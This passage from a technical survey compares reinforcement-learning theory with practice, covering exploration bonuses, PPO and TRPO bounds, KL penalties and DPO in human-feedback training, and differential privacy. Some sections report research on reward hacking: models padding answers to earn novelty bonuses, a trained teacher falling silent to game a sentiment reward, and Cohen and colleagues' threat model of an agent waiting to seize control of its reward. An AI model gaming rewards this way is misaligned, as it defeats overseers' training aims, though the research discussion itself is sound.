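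The proof shows that, with a large enough β, the estimated values are very unlikely to fall below the true ones. If the learner's plan stays among actions it has tried often, its estimates are accurate and the plan is nearly optimal. Otherwise the plan has a real chance of reaching an action with few tries, which can happen only a limited number of times. The proof assumes the learner ignores all data after the first m tries of an action, but in experiments Strehl and Littman got better results with a very large m or no limit.

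Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of bad steps is at most

S²·A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

For the 20-state chain with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 800 billion, while a learner moving at random would find the reward in about two million steps. The bound is still informative about growth, since doubling the length of the chain multiplies the bound by four but roughly squares the random learner's time. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists a later variant of R-MAX, MoRMax, whose bound grows with S instead of S². For the chain, its bound is four billion.

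### Why the bounds fail for images

Many researchers test reinforcement learning on Atari 2600 games, where the learner sees only the screen. Even a screen shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of gray has about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible images. If each image is a state, the bound allows more bad steps than any program could take.

A better proof would not solve this, because the best known lower bound also grows in proportion to S·A. A learner that treats every state separately has to search all of them if the reward could be in any one. To avoid this, the learner must generalize across states, and theorems about learners that generalize need further assumptions. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a theorist's blog post, describes a common assumption called completeness, which requires that one step of planning, applied to any value function the learner can represent, gives another function it can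 represent. Adding a single function to those the learner can represent can break this condition, although engineers expect larger networks to help. The post therefore calls the theory of reinforcement learning "at odds" with its practice.

The bonus also stops working because nearly every screen is new. Nearly every count is therefore zero, and the bonus is the same for a new room as for a familiar room with an enemy one pixel to the left.

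### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a substitute for counts that generalizes across similar screens. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens seen so far. Their model predicted each pixel from its neighbors above and to the left, so a screen that resembled earlier ones got a fairly high probability even if it had never appeared before.

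Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N/n, where N is the number of times the screen had appeared among n screens, and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If one more viewing of a screen raises its probability from 0.010 to 0.019, the pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.981/0.009, or about 1.1. The large rise indicates that the screen is nearly new to the model. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. In a test on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for a completed crossing began near zero and grew roughly in proportion to the true count, but stayed well below it.

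The learner then received a bonus of β/√(N + 0.01) in addition to the game's score. The choice of a square root came partly from theory. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had proved in 2009 that no algorithm with a bonus of at most β/n can be PAC-MDP, because such a bonus shrinks too quickly. When Bellemare and colleagues compared the two bonuses on 60 games, the square-root bonus was ahead after 200 million frames and the 1/N bonus did poorly.

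Bellemare and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by trying several values, not from theory. They settled on a β of 0.05, while Strehl and Littman's theorem calls for about 280 in a problem with 100 states, two actions, γ = 0.99, δ = 5% and m = 1,000. They also trained a neural network to estimate values instead of solving a model of the game, and counted screens without regard to actions. Pseudo-counts equal true counts when the density model is an exact table, so the old guarantee holds in that case, but it does not cover the program that played Atari. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) later extended the analysis of MBIE-EB to learners that merge similar states, which is closer to what a density model does.

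### Montezuma's Revenge

The most striking result came on Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, a player must climb ladders, avoid a creature, fetch a key and return to a door. Most published programs had scored close to zero. After 50 million frames, a program with the bonus had explored 15 rooms and averaged 2,461 points, while the same program without it had explored two rooms. After 100 million frames, the program with the bonus averaged 3,439 points.

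Bellemare and colleagues also mixed the actual total reward of each game into the network's training targets, which accounts for part of their success. Without this change, the program with the bonus still explored more, but its value estimates and its play soon deteriorated.

The benefit across all 60 games was less clear. With A3C, a different learning method, the program failed to beat random play by at least 50% on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it. But in a comparison of three programs, plain A3C had the best average score on 26 games and A3C with the bonus on 24.

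Later methods measured novelty with less computation. *#Exploration* (2016) converted each state to a short code, so that similar states often shared one, and counted the codes in a table. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) replaced counts with a method called RND, which trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and never change, on the screens seen so far. The prediction error is the bonus, since it tends to be large on unfamiliar screens. The bonus would disappear if the predictor learned to copy the random network everywhere, but ordinary training does not seem to find such a copy. RND completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, using nearly two billion frames. No theorem establishes how quickly its bonus should shrink.

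### The re-test on 60 games

By then, published methods differed in their networks, learning algorithms and training time as well as in their bonuses. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested several bonuses in the same strong learning program, Rainbow, and kept everything else fixed. The baseline was ε-greedy, which chose a random action 1% of the time after an early period of heavier exploration. They also tested noisy networks, which use no bonus and explore by adding random noise to a network's weights.

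On the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classified as hardest to explore, the average scores after 200 million frames were as follows:

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
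| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −15.7 |

The bonuses raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge more than sixfold, but on other games they had little effect or lowered scores. RND, the newer method, was hardly better than pseudo-counts when both used the same learning algorithm. Of the 60 games, RND averaged higher than ε-greedy on 25 and lower on 34. Pseudo-counts averaged higher than ε-greedy on 18 and lower on 41, and on Elevator Action they scored zero while ε-greedy scored about 76,000. Noisy networks gave the most consistent improvement.

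Researchers usually set the size of an exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, so Ali Taïga and colleagues checked whether tuning explained their results. Their overall findings did not change when they tuned on five easier games or trained for a billion frames. They suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus, because it replays rare and informative experiences more often. Several of the games were also hard only for the weaker programs of 2016.

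Neither explanation accounts for Pitfall!, where every method scored about zero. Exploration was still the obstacle in that game, and the bonuses did not overcome it.

### Returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm that keeps an archive of interestingly different game situations and the moves that led to each. The algorithm picks a situation from the archive, returns to it without random moves, and only then explores at random. Later it trains a policy on the best routes it has found. On the chain, a program that always returned to the farthest state it had reached would need about two random tries per state, or about 40 in all.

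*First return, then explore* (2020) argues that other methods fail mainly because they forget how to reach promising places, or explore too early and stray on the way there. Its algorithm, Go-Explore, scored over 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and improved the record on Pitfall! by orders of magnitude. Like E3, Go-Explore deliberately travels to the edge of the known states, but it has no comparable guarantee.

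The original version could restore a saved state of the game instead of playing its way back, a considerable advantage that a robot does not have. The 2020 paper also covers a version that returns by following a learned policy. Theory supports the idea that restarts make learning easier. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes a proof for problems where some distribution over states covers every state that good policies might visit. In these problems, a learner that can restart from states it has already visited can learn efficiently without the completeness assumption.

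### Bonuses for language models

Interest in count-like bonuses revived when developers began using reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes only when the answer is complete. Training makes the steps of successful answers more likely, and models tend to settle into a few ways of reasoning.

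*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several exploration methods, including UCB-style bonuses for outcomes, RND applied to reasoning, and scores for how much an answer differs in meaning from others. Plain counts don't work well because a long text hardly ever occurs twice. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that RND and similar methods require extra networks, which are a burden at this scale, and instead uses a bonus like LinUCB's, computed from the model's own internal features. Such bonuses have strong guarantees when rewards are linear in the features, but nobody has shown that this condition holds for language models. *CDE* (2025) also argues against extra modules and proposes a curiosity-based bonus.

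*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERCI, the closest descendant of Strehl and Littman's bonus. MERCI builds on a method for counting with coin flips. Every time a state occurs, the program flips 20 coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. The network's best prediction is the average of all the flips for that state. The average of n flips has an expected square of 1/n, so squaring the prediction gives an estimate of 1/n. When texts never repeat exactly, the network generalizes across similar texts, so the estimate reflects how many similar ones have occurred.

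Zhang and colleagues also simplified the theory by using the fact that adding a token to a text always gives the same new text, so the only uncertainty is about rewards. In their analysis, the uncertainty of an answer is the square root of the summed variances of its steps. For 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, this is 10. Adding up a separate square-root bonus for each step, as many programs do, gives 100 and leads the learner to favor long answers. However, the formula they ran averages the variances over the answer instead of summing them.

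They tested the bonus with two standard training methods, GRPO and DAPO, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The results, in percent, were as follows:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with bonus | DAPO | DAPO with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average of six math benchmarks | 40.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 256 tries | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
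| Database queries, same type of data as in training | 60.7 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Database queries, new type of data | 74.7 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so ten percentage points is three problems. The bonus recovered only part of the variety that training had removed. On the new type of database question, the untrained model found a correct query within 16 tries for 94.6% of questions. That fell to 82.9% after GRPO and to 85.6% after GRPO with the bonus.

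The bonus needed several safeguards before it helped. Models can easily earn a novelty bonus by writing rare characters, pointless repetition or irrelevant code, so Zhang and colleagues filtered out such text. They also kept only the strongest signals that occurred in clusters, and capped the bonus so it could not outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Tests without the filtering showed that it was critical to the results.

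## What is left of the policy-improvement theorem in PPO and in training on human feedback?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have used to train simulated robots and, later, language models. It descends from a 2002 theorem about how far a learner can change its policy and still be sure of improving it. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually add a KL penalty. This penalty resembles a term in that line of theory but has a different purpose and mathematical basis.

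### Conservative policy iteration

Policy iteration, the textbook way to improve a policy, estimates the value of every action under the current policy, then switches to the action with the highest estimate in every state. If the estimates are exact, the switch never makes the policy worse. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) stresses how weak the guarantee is when the estimates are approximate. If they are off by up to e, a switch can lower the policy's value by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 198e for a discount factor γ of 0.99.

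Their remedy was a new policy that, at each step, follows the proposed policy with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the old policy's average choice in the same state. Let A be the average advantage of the proposed policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits.

When the learner first departs from the old policy, it is still in a state that the old policy would have reached, so A measures the gain correctly. Later departures may happen in unfamiliar states, where the proposed actions could be bad. Such a loss requires at least two departures, so for small α the possible loss grows with α² while the gain grows with α. If rewards lie between 0 and R, choosing α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R), with performance measured on the same scale as a single reward.

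Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1. Then α is 0.00025, so the new policy makes the old choice at least 99.975% of the time, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125. The algorithm stops after at most 72R²/e² rounds, where e is now the accuracy of the method that proposes new policies. For e = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 rounds, regardless of the number of states.

The guarantee on the final policy's quality also assumes that the learner can restart from a wide spread of states, which a physical robot usually cannot do. The policy becomes a mixture of all the policies the learner has adopted, which is unwieldy if each one is a neural network. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of the method yet keeps the step-by-step guarantee when the learner approximates its values.

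### The TRPO bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the theorem from mixtures to any pair of policies. Their bound is

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C·max KL(old‖new), with C = 4γa/(1 − γ)².

J is the true expected return, or total discounted reward. L, the surrogate, estimates J using the new policy's actions but the old policy's states, so a learner can compute L from data already collected. The maximum is over all states, and a is the size of the largest advantage.

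The right-hand side never exceeds the true return, and equals it when the two policies are the same. A learner that always picks the policy with the highest right-hand side therefore never gets worse.

With γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600a, where a is the largest advantage. Let α be the largest share of probability that the new policy moves in any state. The surrogate can rise by at most 200αa, because the discounted steps add up to 100 and each gains at most 2αa. The KL divergence in the state with the largest shift is at least 2α², so the penalty is at least 79,200α²a. The gain can exceed the penalty only if α is below 1/396, or about 0.25%. For two equally likely actions, the theorem can guarantee improvement only if neither probability rises above about 50.25%.

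Schulman and colleagues wrote that a penalty this large leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), differs from the theorem in these ways:

- It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, because no single smaller coefficient worked reliably.
- It limits the average divergence over the states visited instead of the maximum over all states, which would impose a separate constraint for every state.
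- It estimates the advantages from samples, whereas the proof takes them as exact.

The limit on divergence was 0.01 in all their experiments on simulated robots. If two actions are equally likely, that limit lets the probability of one rise from 50% to about 57%. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is nearly 800 times the largest divergence for which the bound could guarantee any improvement.

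TRPO nevertheless learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while an older method with a fixed penalty coefficient could not produce forward hopping or walking. Schulman and colleagues found it practical to limit the maximum divergence on only one problem, balancing a pole on a cart, where that version learned somewhat more slowly and otherwise behaved much the same. They reported that TRPO's policies tended to improve steadily, though the theorem no longer guaranteed it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that limiting the average divergence bounds how much worse a step can make the policy, though it does not guarantee improvement.

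### Clipping instead of a divergence

TRPO was complicated to run, and it did not work with some common network designs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for something that ordinary gradient methods such as Adam could handle. PPO uses the ratio r between the new and old probabilities of an action that the learner took. If A is now the estimated advantage of that action, PPO maximizes the average of

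min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A),

where clipping replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose the old policy chose a good action half the time. Raising its probability to 60% brings r to 1.2, and raising it further earns nothing more. If the action was bad and training has raised its probability anyway, the full penalty remains, so the gradient still pushes the probability down.

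The 2017 paper compared this objective with others on seven simulated robot tasks. It scaled the scores so that random behavior scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1.

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | −0.39 |
| Surrogate with a fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |
| Surrogate with a KL penalty that adapts to a target, best setting | 0.74 |
| Clipping, best setting | 0.82 |

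The KL penalty is closest in form to the theorem, but it performed worse than clipping. The clipped version of PPO keeps the bound's surrogate objective and the idea that each update should be small, but it has no divergence term. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that the clipped objective does not formally define a trust region, and that a 2022 theory called mirror learning gives clipping its own guarantee of steady improvement. That guarantee came five years after PPO, so it justifies the algorithm only in retrospect.

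### The details in the code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found nine features in the standard PPO program that the 2017 paper had barely described or left out. They include rescaling rewards, normalizing the learner's observations, starting the networks from special weights and lowering Adam's step size during training. None of the nine is related to policy improvement bounds, and all of them can be added to TRPO too. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 learners for each entry below.

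| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with tuned code details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The code details raised rewards by 9% to 76%. Standard PPO beat plain TRPO by 18% to 38%, but when TRPO used the same details, PPO's lead shrank to 8% on Walker and 2% on Hopper, and TRPO was ahead on Humanoid.

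In the tests, the largest ratios also regularly exceeded the clipping limit. Clipping does not prevent this because every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, which makes the first gradient step the same as without clipping. If that step is large, it can move a ratio far outside the clipping range. The average KL divergence still stayed within the limit that TRPO enforces.

PPO without clipping did better than the bare version of PPO on all three tasks, though standard PPO did clearly better than both on Walker. PPO without clipping had scored −0.39 in the 2017 paper, but there Schulman and colleagues varied only the clipping and penalty settings, while Engstrom and colleagues also tuned the step size and the code details. On Walker, their best step size without clipping was less than a fifth of their best step size with clipping. Small steps were still necessary, but ordinary tuning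 could keep them small without clipping.

### A penalty toward a fixed model

Training on human feedback typically starts with a language model that has already learned from example answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning, often PPO, then changes the language model to maximize

average reward − β·KL(π‖π₀),

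where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this penalty similar in spirit to PPO's trust region, but the two restrict different things. TRPO compares each policy with the one just before it, because the learner's data came from that policy. A learner can obey TRPO's limit at every update and end up arbitrarily far from where it began. The penalty in human-feedback training always refers back to the starting model.

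According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, variety would be lost even with a perfect reward model, because the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among any that tie for first.

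With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z,

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

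Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the β = 1 column.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 44% | 28% | 7% |
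| B | 1 | 30% | 36% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 20% | 34% | 66% |

Always giving answer C would earn the full reward of 2, but with β = 1 the penalty would be ln 10, or about 2.30, so the objective would be −0.30. The objective is 0.77 for the optimal mixture and 0.50 for the starting model. An answer that the starting model would never give also has probability zero in the optimal mixture, whatever its reward.

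Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They offered this as a justification for a penalty engineers already used, and admitted that it gives little guidance on design choices such as how to set β. Neither the formula nor its proof uses the policy-improvement theorem.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to remove both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Human-feedback training commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

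P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

Solving for the reward, as above, leaves the term β·ln Z, which nobody can compute for a real model because it is a sum over every possible text. But Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the difference:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β·ln(π*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β·ln(π*(y₂)/π₀(y₂)).

In the example with β = 1, training multiplied the probability of answer C by 3.43 and that of B by 1.26. The logarithms of these factors differ by 1, which is also the difference between the two answers' rewards. From this difference, we can predict that people prefer C to B 73% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works in the other direction. It starts from a record of which answers people preferred and adjusts the language model until these factors predict the record as well as possible. This is ordinary classification, like predicting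 whether a papaya is good.

Theory clearly inspired DPO, since its loss function is a rearranged theorem. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the ratios can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that changes neither people's preferences nor the best policy. In their tests, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

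The equivalence holds at the exact optimum, provided people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. That model treats disagreement as noise around one shared reward, but people may disagree because they want different things. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Training on a finite dataset with a network that cannot represent every distribution will also stop short of the optimum.

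### When the reward model has extreme errors

The formula identifies the best policy for the reward model's scores, but those scores contain errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty limits the damage from these errors. They split the score into an answer's true usefulness and an error, and found that the penalty's effect depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

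Suppose the starting model's answers have a heavy-tailed score distribution, with probability 1/t³ of scoring above t. A new policy could raise the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This raises the average score by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of 0.013. Raising the probability of scoring above a million to one in a million also adds about 1.5 to the average, but the divergence is only 0.000027. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average score with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the average score by 1 in this way would always require a divergence of about 1.

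If the high scores come from errors and true usefulness is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which fits language models, but it does not require errors to be independent of usefulness. It shows that bad policies with tiny divergence exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing.

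They also proved that the optimal policy's usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, and that usefulness has no upper limit. But they say independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. A search for texts with extreme scores found little to exploit. A model that gave the highest-scoring of these texts 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Other researchers had already found that optimizing against small reward models eventually makes answers worse, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to a link between a reward model's errors and how useful the answers are. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked.

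### When the starting model is only an imitation

The starting model imitates people, and a penalty for diverging from it is supposed to rule out actions that those people would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. Suppose no person in the training data would ever take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% because the data don't rule it out. A policy that matches the model, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

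Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator called Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of every possible computer program and halves a program's weight with each additional bit of length. Any program that predicts human behavior well can be altered by adding an instruction to start maximizing reward once some event E first happens. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data favors the original. If the added instruction takes 100 bits, the altered program keeps at least 2^(−100) of the original's weight. A policy that starts maximizing reward after E therefore has a divergence of at most about 100 bits from the imitator, or 69 in the units used here.

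That total covers the rest of the policy's existence, however long. It is small if E is simple to describe and the reward is simple to compute. Cohen and colleagues argue that a reward-maximizing agent could wait for a suitable event. As training data grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but their number falls extremely slowly. The argument is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent can secure it only by taking control of its reward. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and language models resemble it only loosely.

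Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in a real model. They had Mixtral, an open language model, play a student, and trained a copy of it to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The design of the teacher's network capped its total divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from starting the silence, and continuing it added little.

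With a budget of 10, training can make an outcome certain even if the base model produces it only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent as the trained teacher did, so the trained teacher probably diverged more from human behavior than from the base model, which imitates it. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's conversations better than the trained teachers' in 85% of comparisons for the smaller budget and 89% for the larger. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low divergence per word does not prevent them. The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behavior that the base model merely fails to rule out, but not that the best-rewarded behavior is usually simple, which the theorem also requires.

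Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, a policy close to this imitator is at least that close to the person. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a large model.

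### The penalty in reasoning training

To train models on problems with checkable answers, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Most of the 2025 and 2026 recipes considered here also keep a KL term, though they differ in where they place it and which reference model they use.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that standard human-feedback training subtracts the divergence penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a reason to prefer the second method. A per-token penalty on the reward adds up over the whole answer, which discourages long answers. If the penalty averaged 0.0005 per token, a 4,000-token answer would lose 2 points, more than a correct answer might earn. GRPO instead averages the penalty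 over the answer. *Logic-RL* (2025) also moved the penalty from the reward to the loss, and it adopted GRPO's method of estimating the divergence because the estimates are never negative.

To preserve what the model could already do, some developers keep the penalty for moving away from a fixed model. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, lists the dangers as worse language, drifting formats and answers that exploit the reward. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) also uses a fixed reference.

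Other recipes add a term that keeps the model close to the policy that generated the latest data, which is closer to TRPO. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without this term, GRPO collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, with errors increasing during training. Those models started from scratch, so there was no earlier model to preserve. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the 2015 bound for reasoning models and limits the average divergence from the previous policy. It reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence, but the guarantee still holds because the proof needs only a bound on how much probability moves, and either order provides one. The bound still contains a maximum over all prompts, which the method replaces with an average, as TRPO did.

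*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) drops the penalty for moving away from the base model, citing an earlier finding that models perform better without it. This may be partly because the penalty limits the change in behavior that reasoning training is meant to produce. An automatic check is also usually more reliable than a learned reward model, so there is less error in the reward to guard against. A reward of 0 or 1 rules out the unlimited scores in Kwa and colleagues' argument, but not the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, because their theorem already assumes that the reward has an upper limit.

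## Did differential privacy keep its guarantee on the way to deployment?

In the earlier cases, a theorem was useful if it helped engineers build a program that performed well. Organizations adopt differential privacy for the guarantee itself, which assures people that a published statistic or a trained model will reveal little about any one of them. The idea comes from theoretical computer science, a field close to learning theory. Deployed systems can meet its conditions, but coding errors have broken the guarantee, and in some systems the guarantee holds but is much weaker than the name suggests.

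### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. The definition compares two datasets, d and d′, that differ in one person's data. A randomized computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(d) is in S) ≤ e^ε·P(M(d′) is in S) + δ.

A small ε means nobody can learn much from the output about whether it came from d or d′. The original definition had no δ. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) explains that δ allows the stricter guarantee to fail with a small probability, preferably below one divided by the number of records.

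Randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s, shows how differential privacy works. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have used an illegal drug. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A user then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and a non-user with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Someone who thought a respondent was 50% likely to be a user can be at most 75% sure after hearing the answer.

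The survey still produces useful totals. If a share p of the respondents are users, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% "yes" answers suggest that about 30% are users. With 1,000 respondents, the estimated number of users is typically off by about 27.

### Noise and composition

An organization that people trust with their true answers can add noise to the total instead. One person can change a count by at most 1, and Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to hide that change. At ε = ln 3, the average error is less than one person. At ε = 0.1, it is 10. The noise does not depend on the size of the count, so an error of 10 is negligible for a city of 500,000 but large for a village of 50.

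*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the basic composition rule, which says that the ε of several computations on the same data is at most the sum of their separate ε's, and the same holds for δ. An office that publishes ten statistics at ε = 0.1 each has a total ε of at most 1, so it can treat ε as a budget. The paper also states that no later computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows.

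### Private training of neural networks

Abadi and colleagues applied these ideas to stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network on small random batches of examples. Their version, DP-SGD, repeats these steps:

1. It picks a batch by including each training example independently with the same small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
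4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size.
5. It moves the weights against this noisy average and records how much privacy the step has used.

With C = 4, clipping shrinks a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, to (2.4, 3.2). No example can then change the sum of the gradients by more than 4, while with σ = 4 the noise in each coordinate of the sum is typically about 16. In a batch of 600, the noise in the average is about 0.027 per coordinate, so the model can still learn a pattern that many examples share.

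DP-SGD's privacy proof needs no assumption about the network or its loss. The model is computed from the noisy gradients, so it is at least as private as they are. Adam's regret theorem requires convex losses because it guarantees that learning succeeds, whereas DP-SGD's privacy guarantee holds even if training fails.

The difficult part is calculating the total privacy loss over many training steps. For a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and a 1% chance of including each example, adding up the ε's would give a total in the hundreds. A stronger composition theorem gave 9.34 for the same run. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which tracks how the privacy loss is distributed instead of adding up worst cases, and it gave 1.26. In the earlier cases engineers could replace a theorem's constants with numbers that worked better, but someone who claims a particular ε has to use constants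 that the proof allows. A tighter proof therefore allowed more training steps or less noise for the same ε.

At a δ of one in 100,000, the 2016 system classified handwritten digits with 90% accuracy for ε = 0.5, 95% for ε = 2 and 97% for ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it reached 67% for ε = 2 and 73% for ε = 8, compared with about 80% for the same design without privacy. Both versions used layers trained in advance on images treated as public. Methods have since improved. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists a 2022 result of 81.4% for a larger network trained privately from scratch, while the same type of network gets over 95% without privacy.

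### VaultGemma

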